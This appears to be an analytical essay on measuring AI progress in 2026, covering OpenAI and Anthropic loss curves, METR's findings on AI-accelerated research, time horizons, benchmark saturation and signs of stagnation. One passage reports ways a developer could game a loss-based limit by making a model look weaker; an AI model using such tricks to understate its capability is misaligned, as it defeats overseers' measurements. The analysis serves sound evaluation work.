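According to thezvi, OpenAI's loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 released models, and the lines meet in February 2026. The unreleased model, which they left out of the fit, has a loss 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra. A drop of that size would have taken about sixteen months at the earlier pace of 0.022 a year, and takes about two months at the 2026 pace of 0.156 a year.

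The two slopes differ by a factor of seven, but the factor depends on how analysts fit the lines. Techkoll reports METR's range as four to ten. It also depends on which models they count. Most of the 13 were not OpenAI's best predictors at the time, because the company was shipping cheaper base models than GPT-4.5. A rough alternative is to follow only the lowest loss reached so far:

| Period | Lowest loss, start to end | Fall per year |
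|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (March 2023 to February 2025) | 0.91 to 0.876 | 0.018 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra (February 2025 to November 2026) | 0.876 to 0.761 | 0.066 |

Counted this way, loss fell a little under four times as fast in the later period as in the earlier one, and the bend in the curve is less sharp. Starting from GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 raises the early rate to about 0.05 a year and almost removes the speed-up, because loss dropped so much between those two models. OpenAI was certainly lowering its loss quickly in 2026. That pace was unusual compared with the slow period after GPT-4, but much less so compared with the whole record since 2022.

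Anthropic's loss curve bends less than OpenAI's. Its loss fell by about 0.027 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by about 0.016 a year until April 2026, when Mythos Preview reached 0.250. From there to the unreleased model of November 2026, it fell by about 0.043 a year. METR reached a similar judgment, Techkoll reports. Anthropic's loss seems to have dropped faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had never stayed flat for as long.

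More computing power explains only some of this. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. GPT-4, released in early 2023, took about 2×10^25, so these models used less than five times as much.

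The 2020 scaling formula gives a rough sense of how much improved methods contributed. Loss fell by 24% from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2. Under the formula, a fall that large takes about 260 times the compute if methods stay the same. If Fable 5.2 is one of the models trained with less than 10^26 operations, Claude 1 would have had to use less than 4×10^23, about as much as GPT-3. More likely, Claude 1 used considerably more, and better algorithms and data produced much of the improvement. The formula ignores the loss floor and was fitted to other text, so 260 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. McCandlish, who helped derive the formula, also credits algorithms with a large part of recent gains.

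### Doubts about OpenAI's curve

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible, noting that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and acknowledges that its test set is small.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and GPT-4o switched to o200k, which has about twice as many tokens. A larger vocabulary can cover the same text with fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token even if the model predicts that text equally well.

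If the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code and OpenAI made no correction, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.859 in the old tokens, an improvement on GPT-4 of 0.05 instead of almost nothing. The loss would then have fallen by about 0.036 a year before 2026 instead of 0.022, and the speed-up in 2026 would be about fourfold instead of sevenfold. The curve would bend less sharply, but it would still bend, because a tokenizer change in 2024 cannot cause a fall in 2026. A second tokenizer change in 2026 could cause one. Microsoft says its own model uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI, but nobody has published which tokenizer produced each point on the curve.

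A small test set is less of a problem when two models predict the same text, because much of the luck in choosing that text cancels out. If the difference between their losses varies by about 1 from token to token, 10,000 independent tokens are enough to estimate the average difference to within about 0.02. Neighbouring tokens in a program are not independent, so a real test needs more tokens. Even so, chance could easily explain the 0.002 difference between GPT-4o and o3, but it is very unlikely to explain a fall of about 0.14 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

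The set's content is a bigger worry than its size. OpenAI may have trained its 2026 models on more code, or on code closer in style to its own, which would lower their loss on this set more than on other text. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base offers a partial check. It reached a loss of 0.819 on the same set, and Microsoft presumably did not train on OpenAI's private code, so a model doesn't seem to need inside knowledge of that codebase to get a loss well below GPT-4.5's.

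Training choices may also have distorted the measured loss. Kaplan lists ways a company could game a limit on loss by looking weaker than it is. It could change how training slows down in its last stage, add a second training objective, or leave the format of the test text slightly unfamiliar to the model. Each can raise the measured loss without making the finished product worse, 机器之心 reports. A company that cared mainly about RL results might make some of these choices without trying to look weaker, as OpenAI may have done between 2023 and 2025. Part of the 2026 drop in loss would then come from a return to training choices that suit the measure.

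The bend is smaller once these doubts are taken into account, but the fall remains. Anthropic's loss, which a different company measured on different data, went down in the same year, and an artefact specific to OpenAI's test can't explain that.

### Whether ability sped up too

If loss tracked ability closely, the indices should have bent upward in early 2026. METR looked for such a bend in the ECI and in its own index, the MCI, and found none, according to Techkoll. The table of OpenAI's models doesn't show one either. AECI rose by 22 points in the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3, or 24 a year, while OpenAI's loss was flat. It rose more slowly between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, by 27.4 points in nineteen months, or about 17 a year.

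This fits the METR researchers' hypothesis that better use of long outputs drove the earlier gains and better prediction drove the later ones. The hypothesis comes from a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its reports.

METR spent months studying Anthropic's unreleased models, efficiency records and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. Its public summary of November 2026, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The AECI of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

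METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It thinks most of the present speed-up probably comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though other causes probably mattered in late 2025. It saw no sign of strong diminishing returns for the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR wrote about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish defended the cuts by saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly by how much.

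The AECI chart did survive the cuts, but readers have drawn other lines through it. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) followed only the largest Claude model of each period. Those points fit well with a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump from moving to a bigger model happens once, so this reading implies a smaller lasting speedup than a doubling. thezvi also grants that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. That is harder to defend once the unreleased models are included.

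The blogger nostalgebraist accepts the doubling but questions its cause, pointing out in a November 2026 note in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old pace that year and sped up only in late 2025. Each company doubled its rate once, so neither is improving four times as fast as before. The simplest explanation may be that Anthropic began large-scale RL for reasoning a year or so after OpenAI.

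That would also explain why the industry-wide index shows no new bend in 2026. OpenAI led the frontier while it was improving faster, and Anthropic has since caught up and taken its place. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is somewhat hard to reconcile with this explanation. It gained 7.6 points in four months with no change in loss, so later training was already improving Anthropic's models by February 2025, though perhaps only on a small scale. The rival explanation, that AI helped with research, is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's record, because its engineers also had strong coding agents in 2026 and its index did not speed up. No public evidence separates the two causes at Anthropic.

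The unreleased November model looks like a continuation of the trend. 机器之心 calls its 6.9-point lead over Fable 5.2 a marked leap. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) compares it with the step from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and a reader there calculates that the pace of that earlier step would have led to a score of about 185 by mid-November, close to the model's actual 186.3.

### Time horizons, with their caveats

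METR's other measure, the time horizon, was also rising quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, report that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. The best public models reach 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The older figures that Lee lists imply that growth was slower at first, with the horizon doubling roughly every six months from GPT-4 to o1.

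The growth rate of models' time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR estimates how long people need for each task by averaging the successful attempts, and it treats the result as exact, although some tasks had few attempts and others had none that succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic assumptions about these times. Counting failed attempts as well raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

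The two results are compatible because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. At the present pace, a factor of 2.3 amounts to a little over four months of progress.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for one. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, who would have finished sooner than typical experts. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short, and the models' progress would look slower than it was.

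In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written in May 2026 when the horizon was about 16 hours, Gary Marcus argues that a model that fails half the time is not dependable, and that the chart for 80% success looks much less dramatic. The tasks all involve software, and many recent gains may come from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks instead of larger models. Marcus is right that a 50% horizon doesn't establish reliability. But his argument is weak evidence of a plateau, because by his own description the 80% chart has the same general shape at a lower level.

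Work inside companies is a harder test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. Naam calls the models' abilities impressive, but finds that from June to October 2026 the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied, and that the gap was widening. The comparison includes little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures. Like the Epoch staff's trials, Naam's finding suggests that progress is slower on messy work than on tasks with checkable answers.

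### How each position's expectations fared

Pachocki published his case in November 2026, after most of these results were in, so they test what his view implies more than what he forecast. His view implies that a model with lower loss should be more capable after similar later training, and GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o is consistent with that. It also suggests that a much faster fall in loss should show up somewhere in the indices, but so far it has not.

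These figures do not yet support Pachocki's expectation that small drops will matter more near the floor. GPT-4.5 gained 10 AECI points over GPT-4o for a drop of 0.028. At that rate, the drop of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points even without better RL, but the gain was 27.4. Pachocki could answer that benchmarks miss the new results in mathematics, or that a point at 170 is worth more than a point at 130. Both answers are reasonable, but with either one the index could no longer be used to check his view.

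Ord had forecast a slight slowdown for 2026 and a clearer one from 2027. Instead, METR's time horizons, OpenAI's loss and Anthropic's index all showed progress speeding up in 2026. He was more accurate in expecting scaling to contribute less to progress than it had since 2020. Both METR's finding on training compute and McCandlish's figures suggest that Anthropic's recent gains owed more to methods. But Ord underestimated how much methods would add, and it is too early to test his forecast for 2027.

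Forecasters who expected progress to continue also underestimated it. thezvi recalls that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up from AI research tools, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected them to multiply the pace by only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

The AECI of the best Claude rose by about 50 points between 2024, when Marcus found scores flat, and late 2026. The recurring failures he described persisted, and Epoch's staff were still encountering a form of them by then. The rise in scores counts against the claim that such mistakes stop models from becoming more capable, but it is not evidence that the mistakes are about to disappear.

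If no existing scale has equal steps, as Lewis holds, we should expect the measures to disagree about how much progress changed. In the same year, one company's loss fell about seven times faster than before, the industry's index kept its pace, and time horizons grew tenfold. But on every one of these measures, the best model of November 2026 was ahead of the best model a year earlier, and an ordinal scale is enough to show that.

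Comparing the two companies also helps test Lewis's suspicion that the index itself created the 2024 acceleration. If the index exaggerated differences between about 130 and 140, any company's models should have seemed to speed up as they passed through that range. OpenAI's models did, but nostalgebraist sees no change of pace in Anthropic's until late 2025, although they went from 130 to 140.5 between June 2024 and February 2025. The data are sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist says, but they make it a little more likely that OpenAI's models really did speed up.

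## Which patterns would show stagnation

Language models were still improving in late 2026, but that may not continue. We can specify in advance four patterns that would be evidence of a plateau: loss that nears its floor, capability that stops improving as loss falls, scores that stall on new tests, and questions that successive generations of models keep getting wrong. Causes unrelated to stagnation can produce results that look like each of these patterns.

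### Loss that nears its floor

A flattening loss curve may be close to its floor, or it may be an ordinary power law that can still fall a long way. For example, a curve with a floor of 0.6 and an exponent of 0.15 and a curve with no floor and an exponent of about 0.048 can both give a loss of 1.0 at one unit of compute and 0.80 at 100 units.

| Compute | Loss with a floor of 0.6 | Loss with no floor | Gap |
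|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.883 | 0.894 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.741 | 0.716 | 0.026 |
| 10,000 | 0.700 | 0.640 | 0.060 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.650 | 0.512 | 0.138 |

A developer whose largest run used 100 units would have to detect a gap of 0.012 to tell the curves apart. If differences in training settings can shift a loss by 0.02, the gap is barely visible at 1,000 units and becomes clear only at about 10,000. That is 100 times the largest run, a larger increase than the 70-fold one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Another hundredfold increase from there would lower the loss by 0.05 on one curve and by 0.13 on the other.

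Three losses, measured at equal multiples of compute, are enough to calculate a floor directly:

L∞ = (L₁L₃ − L₂²) / (L₁ + L₃ − 2L₂)

With the first curve's exact losses at 1, 10 and 100 units, the formula gives 0.6. It gives 0.20 if the middle loss is 0.01 too high and 0.70 if that loss is 0.01 too low.

Larger sets of runs have the same weakness. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, generated artificial losses and found two curves that fitted them almost equally well but gave widely different forecasts at larger scales. The usual fitting procedure reports only the best curve it finds, whereas their algorithm works out the range of forecasts from every curve that fits nearly as well. Adding more terms to the formula can make forecasts less reliable. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, explain that power laws with similar exponents look almost identical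 over a narrow range of scales, so small amounts of noise grow into large forecasting errors. They reduce the problem by first fitting the differences between losses, which cancels out the floor.

Leaving the floor out of the fit is no safer. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits the losses of six models from Pythia, a family of open models. Omitting the floor nearly halved the exponent and made the fit's error almost ten times as large.

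A floor depends on how the models are trained as well as on the text. The same paper's fits put it at about 3.18 for shallow models given 50 tokens of context, 2.80 for shallow models given 100, and 1.82 for the much larger models in DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which were trained on different text. The shallow models would have levelled off far above a loss that better models can reach. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) likewise notes that a new training method can change both the floor and the slope. Majumdar divides the floor into a part that extra context can lower and a part that it can't. More data and bigger models lower neither part, so a company that had reached its floor might still get below it by giving the model more of the surrounding code.

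*Small-Scale Experiments* repeated a fit on separate samples of training runs and found that the estimated floor varied wildly. It concluded that such estimates are unreliable until the curve has begun to flatten. The floor also mattered when it compared two transformer designs that differ in where they place a normalisation step. The design that did worse at every size tested would eventually overtake the other if each had its own floor, but would never do so if they had the same one.

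A convincing demonstration would therefore require training models of many sizes with one method, publishing the forecast with its range, and then training a much larger model to test it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published nothing like this, and their series mix base models that differ in size, data and method. An unreleased OpenAI model reached a loss of 0.732, so the floor for OpenAI's test code must be below that. Loss should also fall more slowly as it nears a floor, but OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026.

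### Capability that stops following loss

Loss could also go on falling while models gained nothing useful from it. Pretraining would then be improving predictions that no task depends on.

*Small-Scale Experiments* plotted accuracy on easy tasks, such as grade-school science questions, against loss for both of its transformer designs, and all the models fell on one trend. A developer could add each new base model to such a plot with little extra work. If loss kept falling but accuracy stopped rising, loss would no longer track ability, at least on those tasks.

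Training on more program code could produce the same pattern by lowering a model's loss on code alone. Measuring loss on several unrelated texts would show this, because the loss would fall much faster on code than on the other texts.

Later training can also hide a gain. Even if a developer gives the old and new base models the same RL, comparing one pair of models may not be enough to show whether the new base model is better. Suppose a lower loss should add 3 points to a capability index, and each score is uncertain by about 2 points. The difference between two scores is then uncertain by about 2.8 points, nearly as much as the expected gain. It takes about four such pairs to distinguish a missing 3-point gain from noise.

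Abilities can also appear some time after the loss falls. OpenAI released its first reasoning model eighteen months after GPT-4, and anyone who compared GPT-4 with its predecessors using only 2023 methods would have underestimated what the lower loss had made possible.

So far, capability scores at OpenAI and Anthropic have kept rising as loss has fallen. The closest sign that the two trends are separating is that OpenAI's capability index did not rise faster when its loss began falling faster. The evidence would be much stronger if OpenAI's loss kept falling at the 2026 pace for another year while the index rose more slowly, on tests that still had room for higher scores.

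### Scores that stall on new tests

The most direct evidence of stagnation would be flat scores on new tests that are far from saturated, while developers keep multiplying their compute and research effort. The history of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of hard mathematics problems, shows why it matters that a test is both new and far from saturated.

Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of original problems by more than 60 mathematicians, in November 2024, and leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest ones might resist AI for several years, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. When reasoning models began to solve more of the problems, Epoch added a harder set called Tier 4. Professors and postdoctoral researchers each spent weeks on a small piece of research and turned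 the result into a problem that a computer can mark. At the launch in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and models had solved only 3 of the 50 problems across all attempts. Epoch's website suggested that some problems might resist AI for decades.

By September 2026, after Epoch corrected the set, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 90.2% and GPT-6 Astra 97.6%. Astra also solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

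Epoch keeps 41 of the remaining 43 problems private, and Astra's score of 97.6% on those 41 corresponds to one miss. Its successors can gain at most 2.4 points, so a chart of Tier 4 scores will look nearly flat however much better they are.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test with the opposite problem. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 important problems posed by Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, for at most $300 a problem. Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%, and four other models solved none. In the same month, Astra scored close to the maximum on another mathematics test.

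A model with a 3% chance of solving each problem would solve none of the 68 about one time in eight, so a successor could score 0% without being any worse. Scores also depend on the budget, since every failed attempt ran out of money or time before it produced a valid proof. Astra solved three more problems when Epoch AI did extra runs, mostly with larger budgets. These runs cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. Astra solved one of the three problems in two out of four attempts, and each of the other two in one out of three.

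A useful test therefore needs scores near the middle and plenty of questions. If two models each answer about half the questions correctly, chance alone can produce a difference of 17 percentage points on a 68-question test, compared with about 4.5 points on a 1,000-question test. The noise is somewhat smaller if both models find the same questions hard. A real 10-point improvement could go unnoticed on a test the size of the Erdős set.

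No fresh test with mid-range scores yet shows several generations of models without improvement. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, now about 41%, has been rising quickly, and average scores rose between the rounds of Epoch's staff trials.

### Questions that every generation misses

Average scores can rise while models keep missing the same set of questions. Suppose an old model misses 100 of 1,000 questions and its successor misses 60. If the misses were unrelated, the two models would share about 6. Sharing 58 would suggest a persistent core of failures, since the successor would have fixed 42 of the old failures and made only two new mistakes.

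But both models tend to get hard questions wrong, so 6 is too low a baseline. Suppose 100 of the questions are hard and 900 are easy.

| | 100 hard questions | 900 easy questions | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model's misses | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| New model's misses | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Shared misses expected by chance | 35 | 0.3 | 35.3 |

Difficulty alone now accounts for 35 shared misses. A researcher can correct for this by dividing the excess over the baseline by the largest possible excess:

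κ = (shared misses − expected) / (maximum − expected)

The new model misses only 60 questions, so the two models can share at most 60 misses. With 58 shared misses, κ is 0.92 against the baseline of 35, so there is still evidence of a fixed core after the correction. With 38 shared misses, κ is 0.59 against the naive baseline of 6 but only 0.11 against the baseline of 35, which could be due to chance.

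*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) applies a correction of this kind to GPQA Diamond, the PhD-level science test. Every model answered each question five times, which gives up to 25 pairs of answers for any two models, and the paper counts how often both gave the same wrong answer. Because some wrong options attract nearly every model, it sets a separate baseline for each question, calculated without the two models being compared. On some questions, two models agreed on a wrong answer less often than the baseline predicted.

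Several studies have found that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if they are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base design. So as models improve, their remaining mistakes become more alike. The study cautions that some questions are harder than others, and that accurate models may tend to choose the wrong options closest to being right.

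Wrong answer keys can produce the same convergence, because two good models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. If 55 of the 1,000 keys were wrong, the old and new models would share those 55 misses, and the new model would have made only 5 real mistakes. Nearly all of the apparent fixed core of 58 would come from errors in the test.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found that they erred on the same questions in the same direction. Across four data sets, the correlation between different models' errors ranged from 0.41 to 0.83, and it was still 0.40 to 0.69 after the researchers removed a trend with magnitude that the models shared. An audit found possible faults in the reference answers to 5.5% of the questions, but dropping those questions changed the average error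 per question by only 5.3%, so faulty answers were not the main cause. Averaging several models' estimates would not remove these shared errors.

The way researchers run a test can also create a false pattern. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no detectable links between one model's errors on different questions when the model answered each question independently. Links appeared when the questions in a run shared a random seed or worked examples. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model.

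These studies mostly compare models of the same period, so they can't show whether the next generation will inherit the errors. *Feedback Friction* (2025) comes closer because it compares Meta's Llama 3.3 with two Llama 4 models. Of the problems that at least one model missed, all three missed 35.7% on AIME, the high-school mathematics contest, 6.9% on GPQA and 0.7% on five-digit multiplication. The multiplication figure is hard to reconcile with a fixed core of errors. The AIME figure is weaker evidence for one than it looks, because the measure doesn't account for how often each model fails. Three models whose errors were unrelated, each missing 70% of the problems, would share about 35% of their failures by chance.

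FrontierMath is the clearest example of a core of persistent failures that later disappeared. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), a researcher ran GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems in the three easier tiers. A single run solved 29% of them and all 32 together solved 46%, but each doubling of the number of runs added less, and the last added only 1.5 percentage points. Combining the runs of every model Epoch had tested raised the total to 57%, or 165 problems. GPT-5 then tried ten randomly chosen unsolved problems another 100 times each and solved none.

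More attempts at the same level of ability were clearly becoming less useful. Epoch AI therefore proposed separating later gains on the 165 problems that some model had already solved, which would show greater reliability, from gains on the other 125, which would show new ability. Models have since shown new ability on Tier 4, where they had solved only 3 problems at launch and had solved every remaining one by September 2026. A new generation of models can therefore solve problems that remained unsolved after thousands of attempts by earlier ones.

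Evidence of a fixed core of failures would be a set of questions with checked answers that every generation of models fails on every attempt, and that does not shrink while the models improve elsewhere. No published study follows the same questions through enough generations of leading models to establish that such a core exists.

### False alarms

When a test's answer key contains mistakes, a model that answers every question correctly scores below 100%. According to Lee, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU contain errors, so such a model can't score much above 93%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. That gain of only 3.8 points closed more than half of the gap to the highest score a model could get by answering correctly.

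FrontierMath had far more errors than its makers expected. They first estimated that 7% of the problems were wrong, and in October 2025 Epoch allowed for 10% when it judged that another 20% were probably beyond the models of the time. After OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models, Epoch used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems and had mathematicians check them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. If all 19 errors had caused right answers to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 62%. Some of the problems that Epoch judged out of reach in 2025 may have seemed so only because their listed answers were wrong.

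The timing of releases can make steady progress look like a stall. If ability rises by one point a month but companies release their best models in January and September, a chart of record scores stays flat for eight months and then jumps by eight points. Records also depend on which company releases a model. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index. It scored 164 on Epoch's software index, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167, so the software record did not change. Charting each company's models separately would avoid some of this confusion.

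Poor testing methods can hide a model's ability. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two runs of Astra on a test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The second run also cost less, at $19,000 against $26,000. Anyone who compared an older model's score from the better harness with Astra's from the standard one could have concluded that progress had stopped. Smaller choices, such as the token limit, also affect scores. GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath's easier tiers under Epoch's usual token limit and 29% with ten times as many tokens.

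### False comfort

A stalled model can also appear to improve if it saw the test questions, or discussions of them, during training. Its rising score then partly measures memory, and the fixed core of failures seems to shrink because the model has learned those particular answers.

Researchers can check for memorization by keeping some questions or answers secret. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see every problem in the easier tiers, though not all the solutions, while Epoch AI withheld part of Tier 4 completely. According to Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the easier-tier problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch withheld. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the visible problems and 55% of the hidden ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is some reassurance that memory did not drive the results,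 but the hidden part of Tier 4 had only 20 problems, so two more right answers would have raised the score there by 10 points.

The Erdős set starts with less risk that models have seen the answers, because nobody had published a solution to any of its problems when Epoch chose them. That advantage will fade as solutions are published and enter training data, so Epoch plans to leave out problems solved before a model's training data end and compare all models on the rest. Failures will stay informative even then. If a later model can't solve a problem that an earlier one solved, the failure looks worse if the later model may have seen the answer.

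Tuning is harder to detect because the developer need not have seen any of the test questions. It can train a model on similar ones, as OpenAI did before the o3 preview was tested on ARC-AGI puzzles. The model does get better at that kind of question, but its score no longer shows how well it will do on other work. To measure the effect, researchers can write a new test of the same skill in a different form and give both tests to the old and new models. If the new model gains 20 points on the familiar test and 2 on the unfamiliar one, most of its apparent progress is specific to the familiar test.
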